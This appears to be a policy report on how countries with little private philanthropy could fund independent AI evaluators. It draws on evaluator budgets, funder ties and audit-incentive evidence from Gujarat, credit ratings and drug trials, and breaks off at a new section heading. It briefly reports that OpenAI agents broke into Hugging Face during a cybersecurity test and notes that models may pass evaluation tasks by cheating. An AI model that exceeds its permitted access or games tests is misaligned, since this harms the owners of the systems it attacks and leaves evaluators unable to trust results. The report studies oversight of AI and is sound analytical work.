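# How to fund independent AI evaluators where private philanthropy is weak

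## What AI evaluators do, what they cost and who pays them now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build them and test them before release. Independent evaluators, which no developer owns or directs, run their own tests or check developers' safety claims, and report what they find. METR and Epoch AI, both American non-profits, are among the best known, and several governments also run testing institutes.

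Most private evaluators depend on donations, and much of that money comes from a few American and British sources. A country without such donors has to fund evaluators through taxes, levies, fees, contracts or subscriptions. Which of these could work depends on what an evaluation involves, what it costs, and how much of a developer's influence over an evaluator comes from money.

### From access to publication

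An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do when left to act, or whether its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's own results, bring in independent methods and add expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding role, in which outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims and judge the whole organisation against standards, using confidential information as well as public products.

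The work begins with access. Anyone can query a public model, but testing one before release requires the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues distinguish several depths of access:

- **Black-box:** the evaluator sends inputs and studies the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the evaluator also sees part of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning.
- **White-box:** the evaluator can inspect the model's internal parameters and activity.
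- **Outside-the-box:** the evaluator gets training data, source code, internal documents or versions of the model without safety restrictions.

In January 2026 most evaluators had only black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. In September, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations were still done without access to developers' live internal systems.

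Once the staff have access, they connect the model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. They then set it tasks and read the records of what it did, because a model may pass a task by cheating. Brundage and colleagues list other obstacles, including faults that appear only after hours of running, tight limits on the number of queries, and developers who change the model during a test without notice. The evaluator then interprets the scores, often by comparing them with the performance of human experts, and writes up the results. The developer usually sees a draft before publication.

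METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, meaning models that act on their own over many steps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, and asked each to approve the confidential facts METR wanted to publish. It then wrote one public report and sent the companies a courtesy copy a week before publication.

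### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator's independence depends as much on who chooses it, who grants it access to the model and who controls publication of its findings as on who pays it. A developer that pays the evaluator nothing can still control selection, access and publication.

METR's second large assignment of 2026 illustrates the distinction. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the assignment in unusual detail, which allows a comparison with the earlier report.

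| Power | METR's risk report | Wijk and colleagues' inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | METR's donors; the companies supplied the models | METR took no fee; OpenAI supplied free computing credits |
| Choosing the evaluator | METR ran the exercise; each company decided whether to join | OpenAI issued the invitation and set the dates in scope |
| Controlling publication | Companies could redact their own confidential information, or leave silently before approving any; they could not veto the report | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
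| Granting access | Each company | OpenAI, for six days on its premises |

Donations settled only part of the first row. METR is open about the rest. It says in the risk report that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this influenced their judgement during editing. They stand by their conclusions in both cases.

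OpenAI could cut text from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, stop the free credits or invite nobody next time. For these reasons, a reader commenting on the copy on the forum LessWrong thought the word "independent" indefensible. The comment is accurate about OpenAI's powers but goes too far as a verdict on the findings. OpenAI twice asked the researchers back after they had raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data, and they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag.

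Evaluators have begun to propose minimum conditions for their own work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises these conditions, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. A funding scheme can meet the pay condition on its own, but access requires either a developer's consent or a law.

### What the work costs

Staff are the largest expense. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to its tax filing, available through ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The best-paid person in the filing received about $268,000, including pay from related organisations. That is less than the minimum in METR's 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, which offers $286,000 to $503,000 to people who run evaluations. Ten such people would cost $2.9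 million to $5 million a year, before computing and office rent.

These are American salaries, but evaluators in other countries would face the same competition for staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in a fundraising appeal, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that checking a developer's safety arguments takes people who could otherwise work for the developer, and that fast-rising pay at AI companies limits whom METR can hire. METR's *Careers* page accordingly promises base salaries competitive with those at the top laboratories. An evaluator in a poorer country might pay less for office staff and test participants, but it would still compete for the same few researchers unless it could train its own or persuade some to return from abroad for less pay.

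Computing is the second large expense. Developers charge for the use of a model by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the Hugging Face inquiry, an investigation by three people, used roughly $400,000 of tokens, all covered by free OpenAI credits. That is about 5 per cent of METR's total spending in 2024. The cost was high because the researchers had some 1,300 very long records of agents at work, far more than three people could read, and gave much of the reading to AI agents. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the model they used belonged to the same family as the ones that had carried out the attack. An evaluator with $400,000 of its own could have chosen a different company's model.

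Evaluators need human comparison tests to interpret a model's score. To learn that a model can do a task that takes a skilled person a day, they have to find skilled people and time them. In a 2025 trial, METR paid experienced programmers $150 an hour to do 246 software tasks, some with AI help and some without. The tasks averaged about two hours, which implies around $75,000 in pay. This expense grows as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that can complete some programming tasks that would take a person weeks. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a three-week task costs $18,000, and a sound comparison needs several attempts at each of many tasks.

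Security adds staff and slows the work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. Another METR job advertisement, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, lists pay of $328,000 to $579,000, more than for the people who run the tests. When evaluators work on a developer's premises, the developer covers part of the cost of security, which is a second in-kind subsidy in addition to the free tokens.

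The cost of legal risk is harder to estimate. Evaluators usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each developer, as Brundage and colleagues describe, and each contract needs a lawyer's attention. Some tests also require researchers to break a product's terms of use, for instance by spreading a harmful project over several accounts to see whether the company notices. A small organisation may decide against such tests unless it has a legal safe harbour, which is a promise that good-faith testers will not be sued.

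Narrower work can be much cheaper. The British government received offers of about £64,000 for an outside review of its testing institute's risk-assessment methods, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. A country could commission many such reviews for the cost of one organisation like METR, but they would not replace testing the models themselves.

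### Who pays today

AI developers pay for most evaluations because they do most of the testing themselves. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing its abilities, risks and test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping study from 2026, traced every evaluation in 75 such cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal and about 166 came from outside. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. Their funding is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The count relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, and it gives a brief check the same weight as a month of testing, so it is a better measure of how visible outside work is than of how much is done.

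Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred full-time specialists in frontier AI safety evaluation. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, a London evaluator, at 15 to 20, while the British state institute had more than 100 technical staff. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards, are all in the United States or Britain. However, governments elsewhere, including those of Japan, Singapore and South Korea, have taken part in joint tests, and SaferAI, which grades developers' safety practices, is French.

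METR has gone further than most to keep developers' money out. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of its $13.6 million revenue in 2024. On its own website METR names its supporters, among them:

- the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organiser TED, which gave METR its first large grant
- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street
- American foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences
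- pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden
- the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Barnes was once open to donations from AI developers' employees, provided that senior decision-makers were excluded and these donations made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page.

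A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, on the risk of losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender with six lots, one of which covers the same subject, although METR does not name the tender. FAR.AI, another evaluator, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

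Epoch AI, which builds tests of AI ability and tracks trends in the industry, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22,732,096 in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's listed grants since June 2022 total $47.8 million. The other donations with stated amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied roughly 96 per cent of the combined sum. The page leaves out gifts under $70,000 and income from contracts.

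Those contracts include work for the companies whose models Epoch AI measures. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics test, FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients. Epoch AI says it asks for full editorial control over anything publishable and charges at least what industry consultants would. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that they will rise in value when its work matters most. This is a sound hedge, but it gives an organisation that informs the public about AI a financial interest in the industry's success.

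A more ordinary danger of relying on a few large grants is that they end. Redwood Research reported about $10 million in revenue for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its reserves. Its filing does not explain the drop, which may only reflect a gap between two grants. A state laboratory or a body funded by a levy would seldom see its income fall so sharply. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such work unpredictable and insufficient, and Redwood's accounts support the first claim.

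### Donors with interests of their own

Donations let an evaluator work without being paid by a developer, but some donors have their own ties to developers. The clearest documentary evidence is Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its $124 million funding round, which named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other participants. All three are donors to evaluators or have ties to their donors. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both Epoch AI and METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also supports both. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field. The 2021 announcement does not show whether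 the three investors still hold shares.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. He has repeatedly disclosed the marriage in public, along with a pledge, not legally binding, to give away 80 per cent of Amodei's shares in the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced grants, but claimed that no mechanism existed to prevent it. That claim is too strong. Open Philanthropy required staff who investigate grants to declare relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests at least once a year, and Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list. These rules do not cover the principal donors, who can invest where they like and stop giving when they like.

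These ties don't prove that any results were biased, and the only case with numbers suggests they were not. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among the developers it grades, as a reader who knew only about the funding would expect. But it has also repeatedly lowered the company's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, which that reader would not expect.

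### What weak philanthropy means

In this report, a country has weak philanthropy if its private donors cannot or will not cover an AI evaluator's running costs for several years. National giving totals are a first guide. The Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity, compared formal giving by individuals in 24 countries in 2016. The figures are old, but few later comparisons cover so many countries on a consistent basis.

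| Country | Individual giving as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.44% |
| United Kingdom | 0.54% |
| South Korea | 0.50% |
| India | 0.37% |
| Germany | 0.17% |
| Finland | 0.13% |
| Japan | 0.12% |
| France | 0.11% |
| Switzerland | 0.09% |
| China | 0.03% |
| Mexico | 0.03% |

Low capacity to fund evaluators can have three causes, which call for different remedies. One is limited wealth. Indians gave more than twice the share of national income that Germans did, but this came to about $6 per person, compared with $70 in Germany and more than $800 in the United States. Giving a larger share of income does not help much when researchers' salaries have to match what American companies would pay them.

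Weak tax incentives are another cause of low giving, and the easiest for a government to change. In 2016 Finland allowed individuals to deduct only gifts to universities and similar research bodies, so a donor to an independent testing group would have received no deduction. But tax relief does not guarantee high giving. France returns 66 per cent of most charitable gifts through the tax system, among the most generous terms anywhere, yet French giving was still lower than Finland's as a share of GDP.

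The remaining cause is a shortage of foundations willing to fund watchdogs, which can occur even in countries with many foundations. Switzerland has more than 13,000 charitable foundations, but few are used to funding what an evaluator needs, which is years of general running costs for technical work that may embarrass powerful companies. The amount needed is not the obstacle in a rich country. METR's entire spending in 2024 equalled about 0.3 per cent of what French individuals gave in a year, on the 2016 figures, and a little over 2 per cent of what Mexicans gave. Foreign foundations can fill the gap where the law allows.

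Epoch AI depends on one grant-maker for its funding, and that grant-maker depends on one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The high national total of charitable giving therefore does not fully explain why the United States has evaluators. A country could double its giving without producing such donors, and a much less generous country might happen to have them.

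## How the source of payment changes what an evaluator reports

A payer can bias an evaluator's findings only if it can punish an unfavourable report or reward a favourable one. Of the ways a developer can influence an evaluator, money is the easiest to study, because other industries have paid for audits in several ways and researchers have compared the results. Much of this research concerns shading, which means making a report more favourable than the evidence warrants by changing a number, leaving out a finding or softening a conclusion.

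### When shading pays

An auditor that cares only about money gains from shading a report when

**q × V > p × L**

- **q** is the added chance of losing the client by telling the truth.
- **V** is the client's future value to the auditor.
- **p** is the chance that someone catches the auditor shading.
- **L** is the auditor's loss if caught, including fines, a lost licence and the departure of other clients.

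Suppose a client is worth $1 million to an auditor, an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, and an auditor caught slanting the report would lose $3 million.

| Situation | Expected loss from honesty (q × V) | Expected loss from shading (p × L) | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor; 10% chance of detection | $500,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
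| Client chooses the auditor; 20% chance of detection | $500,000 | $600,000 | No |
| Random assignment; 10% chance of detection | $0 | $300,000 | No |

Under random assignment, the client cannot dismiss the auditor or hire it again, so q falls to zero. This remedy is more robust than better detection because it still deters shading when the client is worth more to the auditor. If the client were worth $2 million, a 20 per cent chance of detection would no longer be enough.

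The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work. An auditor that invents its results saves the expense of testing, and this saving belongs on the left-hand side, along with any bribe. If the saving is $100,000 and the chance of detection is only 2 per cent, the expected penalty is $60,000, and inventing the results is profitable even though the client has no say over the auditor's next job. Random assignment therefore needs to be combined with some checking of the auditor's work.

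Some psychologists doubt that incentives are the main problem. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they want to. If so, changing auditors' incentives would do little. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

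Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for inaccurate reports.

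Audit prices suggested that the safeguards had failed. Factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some audit firms were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative on all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group. The treatment had four parts.

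| Part | Control group | Treatment group | Main term affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random | q |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat fee of about $900 | q, and whether the fee covered the work |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced | p |
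| Accuracy pay, second year only | None | About $700 to $1,050 an audit, depending on agreement with the back-checks | L |

Near the end of the second year, engineers also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution under both systems.

In the control group, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant with the legal limit. The misreporting was especially blatant for airborne particles, where auditors put 7 per cent of readings above the limit and the engineers put 59 per cent above it. Auditors also put 73 per cent of particle readings just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with the engineers' 19 per cent. A report of narrow compliance is less likely to attract a regulator's attention than a report of a breach, and inventing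 a reading costs less than taking one.

The treatment cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. Several firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the treatment, so better auditors do not explain the result. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Bazerman's argument, at least for falsified measurements. It is weaker evidence about judgements that are sincere but biased.

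The factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives this as a 28 per cent reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think those readings were genuine, however, because the plants had long records of violations.

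The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all the reductions came from the worst plants. This is because the regulator mainly punished large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases in which a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in which a plant exceeded it by less than half. Truthful audits changed behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow. An AI evaluator should not expect the same effect if no regulator, customer or developer makes decisions based on its reports, even if its funding gives it no reason to misreport.

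More scrutiny without better incentives achieved less. The project report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but the preliminary analysis showed no statistically significant fall in pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including some of the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the benefit figure rests on strong assumptions, and that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

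A blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more truthful than those whom polluters choose, and called the old system a straw man. The blogger noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works such as schools. This is a counterexample to the researchers' statement that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor. But the old system was hardly a straw man, since companies in most countries still hire their own financial auditors. And although the direction of the result may have been obvious, the trial also measured the size of the effect and found that the same audit firms changed their reports quickly, which were harder to predict.

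### Why the experiment cannot credit one part

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the back-checks or the accuracy pay. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed to test different combinations on different groups of plants, and 473 plants were too few to give meaningful estimates for each group.

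There is some evidence that the accuracy pay had an effect. Pollution readings in treatment reports fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the pay began in the second. Readings in the control group did not jump. But the timing of the pay was not randomised, and something else may have changed between the two years. There is weaker evidence that back-checks helped. Auditors in the control group reported more accurately after engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

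The researchers also had theoretical reasons for combining the four parts. With a central fund alone, plants could still choose a lenient auditor. With back-checks alone, auditors could still gain business from a reputation for leniency. With higher pay alone, auditors could keep the extra money, and random assignment alone would do little good if the fee did not cover the tests. These arguments are plausible, and the formula supports them, but the experiment did not test the parts separately, so a government that copies only one cannot assume it will get any of the benefit.

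The researchers raised the central fund's money for the study, which also limits what the experiment can show about funding. They did not test a fund that depends on a yearly vote in parliament, or one that the industry pays for through a levy and might lobby to shrink.

### What regulators kept

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment, dates the change to 23 January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. The plants pay for the audits, but at a fixed rate.

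The back-checks fared worse. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, stated that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. Four years later, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were reading the audit reports themselves and that nobody was repeating measurements on site. Officials didn't explain why, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors as possible reasons. Paying auditors for accuracy, the part with the most evidence of its own, was not among the three changes the researchers had recommended.

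Gujarat stopped plants from choosing their auditors but did little to make false reports more likely to be caught. An auditor there no longer gains future business by being lenient, but it can still save money by skipping measurements, and a plant can still offer it a bribe. No later study has measured whether the 80 per cent improvement lasted without the back-checks.

Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but then kept their existing rules, under which companies certified their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had a ready supply of outside auditors or a court order requiring them.

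The national government has since adopted random assignment. In the Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires a "random assignment method" for matching registered auditors to projects. It also bars auditors from working on projects in which they have a financial interest or for which they have provided other services. But the rules leave several openings:

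- They leave the size of the audit fee, and the way companies pay it, to later guidelines.
- They list audits that a company itself assigns among an auditor's permitted tasks, which sits awkwardly with random assignment.
- They tell the supervising agency to monitor auditors' performance but set no share of audits for back-checks.
- They impose strict confidentiality on auditors.

Government officials can also overrule an auditor, because an official's report prevails where the two conflict. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, argues that this reduces private audits to advice, and notes that nobody has to publish the findings. An honest official could correct a lenient auditor, as a back-check would, but a compliant one could suppress a harsh report. Without publication, outsiders could not tell which had happened.

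India has written random assignment into national law, but the system is barely running and there are no results from it yet. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council, a state body, to manage it. The council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* told would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon, and its *Corrigendum* asked readers to disregard draft guidelines that had gone online by mistake. On 1 December 2026, India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026) was still explaining to businesses how to prepare.

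### Credit ratings, garages and drug trials

Gujarat's auditors were falsifying measurements in a market with weak enforcement. Research on credit ratings, vehicle inspections and drug trials also shows how payment affects reports, but none of it includes an experiment as strong as the one in Gujarat.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s investors paid for most ratings, but today the borrower, known as the issuer, usually pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, examines this change. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those dates, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once it also charged issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees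 or had weaker credit quality, where the temptation to give high ratings was greatest. Moody's ratings of the same bonds provide a good comparison, but the evidence comes from a single change of fees at one company.

*The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation* (2011), by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, compares company ratings from Standard & Poor's, which the rated companies pay, with those from Egan-Jones, which investors pay. According to Duflo and colleagues, the gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where Standard & Poor's plausibly had more business at stake. This is more direct evidence that payment affects ratings than an average gap would be, because Egan-Jones might be harsher for reasons unrelated to payment. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study of a single agency by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, which found that staff who monitored existing ratings judged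 complex debt products more accurately than colleagues who dealt with new business, and that the differences predicted later downgrades.

Vehicle inspection is a case where clients can choose among many auditors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state capped the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. Garages with more rivals nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The study did not assign competitors at random, so differences between neighbourhoods may explain part of the pattern, but the loss of failed customers is what the formula predicts.

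In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), Thomas Hubbard found that Californian drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, so competition for their business led to more passes, though competition normally improves a service. If a government encourages many evaluators to compete for developers' business in the hope of improving AI testing, it could get more passes too.

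Drug trials differ because falsified data are probably not the main problem. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review by the international medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in every 100 studies without company sponsorship reported that the product worked, about 76 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

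Yet the sponsored studies were no worse on standard checks of method, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Companies may sponsor trials of more promising drugs, which would account for some of the difference. They also decide what to compare, at what dose and by which measure. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that 90 per cent of the company-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's drug. The drugs could not all have been better than one another, so the pattern cannot be explained by companies sponsoring more promising drugs. A payer can choose a question for its likely answer, and a back-check would find nothing wrong because the measurement itself is accurate.

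### Should buyers or sellers pay?

The evidence on ratings seems to favour charging the people who use a report rather than the company it describes. Konrad Stahl and Roland Strausz reach the opposite conclusion in *Certification and Market Transparency* (2017), a theoretical paper about products whose quality buyers cannot see. They consider how much a certificate reveals when the certifier is honest.

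Suppose a product is worth $100 to a buyer if it is good and $40 if it is bad. If sellers can buy certificates, the makers of good products will buy them to justify a high price. Buyers then infer that an uncertified product is probably bad, so they learn something about every product on the market, including those that nobody tested.

Now suppose that buyers pay for testing. A product costs $90 and a test costs $5. A buyer who skips the test and gets a bad product loses $50, so the test is worth its price only if at least 10 per cent of the products on sale at $90 are bad. If every expensive product were good, nobody would pay to check, and sellers of bad products could safely raise their prices. Buyers pay for tests only if some sellers cheat, so a certifier that depends on buyers' fees profits from a market that remains partly opaque. Stahl and Strausz conclude that seller-paid certification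 is better wherever transparency benefits society. They add that it is also more profitable for the certifier, so governments need not impose it.

Stahl and Strausz assume that certificates are accurate, but the conduct of Gujarat's auditors and, less blatantly, of the rating agencies casts doubt on that assumption. The two sets of findings are compatible if the seller pays but has no control over who does the testing or what the tester earns from the result. Gujarat's system has come close to this since 2015, because plants pay a fixed fee to an auditor they did not choose.

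The argument from silence also depends on outsiders being able to see who declined a test. If a developer can withdraw unnoticed, as METR's risk report allowed at first, outsiders learn little from its absence. A scheme that relies on developers wanting to prove their safety would have to publish which developers it invited.

In the theory, buyers suffer the consequences of a bad product, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who never bought or used it. Neither a developer nor its customers would pay enough for tests that mainly protect those people, which is the usual economic argument for funding them with public money or a compulsory charge.

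### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries. Some features of AI increase the pressure on evaluators to slant their reports, and others make the remedies that worked in Gujarat less effective.

#### Few clients

A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit lost about 7 per cent of its work if one client left. An evaluator that worked equally for five developers would lose 20 per cent if one left. Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can encourage honesty, because a few well-known auditors have more reputation to protect. But they judge from recent American experience that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

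Random assignment is still possible with only a handful of evaluators. Each would often be assigned the same developer again, but its chance of that would not depend on its last report, so q would stay at zero for assigned work. Developers could still reward leniency in other ways, however. They could commission other research from the evaluator, as several already do from Epoch AI, or hire its staff. A ban on side contracts would help, but in a field with only a few hundred specialists it might disqualify some of the best candidates.

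Reassigning evaluators every year would also waste expertise, since an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complex work. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither shorten nor extend, would preserve the evaluator's incentive to report accurately.

#### Access

Removing fees does not reduce V to zero. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need access to the developer's unreleased models to do work that donors will fund and readers will notice. If this access is worth $800,000 and a harsh report adds a 50 per cent chance of losing it, the expected loss from honesty is $400,000, more than the $300,000 expected loss from shading in the first example. METR's admissions about its editing show a mild form of this pressure.

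Gujarat's plants could not legally turn away their auditor. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet roughly 30 per cent still submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules covered them. A central fund for AI evaluation would have even less power to compel developers, who could refuse the evaluator assigned to them by lottery unless a law required them to admit it.

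#### Repeating the test

The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, typically ten days after the auditor, and compared both readings with a legal limit. AI evaluations are harder to repeat. The developer may have changed the model, and two skilled teams can get different results from an identical one because they gave it different tools or instructions. If a back-check finds a dangerous ability that the first evaluator missed, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilful. The difficulty of telling which lowers p for an evaluator that shades its findings, and it also exposes honest evaluators to unfair penalties. Paying for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would be risky because evaluators could learn to match one another rather than look for something new.

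Back-checks could still verify part of the evaluator's work. The developer could preserve the exact version of the model the evaluator tested, and the evaluator could keep complete records of each run. A second team could then repeat a random 20 per cent of the tests and regrade the records. This would catch invented or misread results for much less than the cost of a fresh evaluation, though the second team would need the same access and security clearance as the first.

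It would not catch a decision to avoid an awkward test or to describe a worrying result in mild language. Drug trials are a closer guide than pollution audits, because the bias in sponsored research comes largely from how questions are chosen and answers are presented. Medical journals responded by requiring researchers to register a trial's main measures before it begins. An evaluator could likewise publish its planned tests, and the results that would count as alarming, before it sees the model. It would need freedom to add tests later, since some of the most important findings about AI agents have been unexpected, but it could not drop a planned test unnoticed.

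#### Other payers

The formula applies to anyone who can withdraw support. For a donor-funded evaluator, V includes the next grant, and q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that grant. For a state institute, V is next year's budget. A government that is seeking a developer's investment, or that uses the developer's models in its own ministries, may prefer a favourable report. Under public funding, the developer no longer pays the evaluator, but q falls to zero only if ministers cannot cut the institute's budget or replace its director in response to its findings.

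## Testing institutes paid from the government budget

Several governments run tax-funded institutes that test AI models. Ministers, not developers, control these institutes' income. The British and American institutes are the best documented. A dispute between their governments in September 2026 also tested how much a large budget helps an institute with no legal right to see a model.

### From the annual vote to the testers

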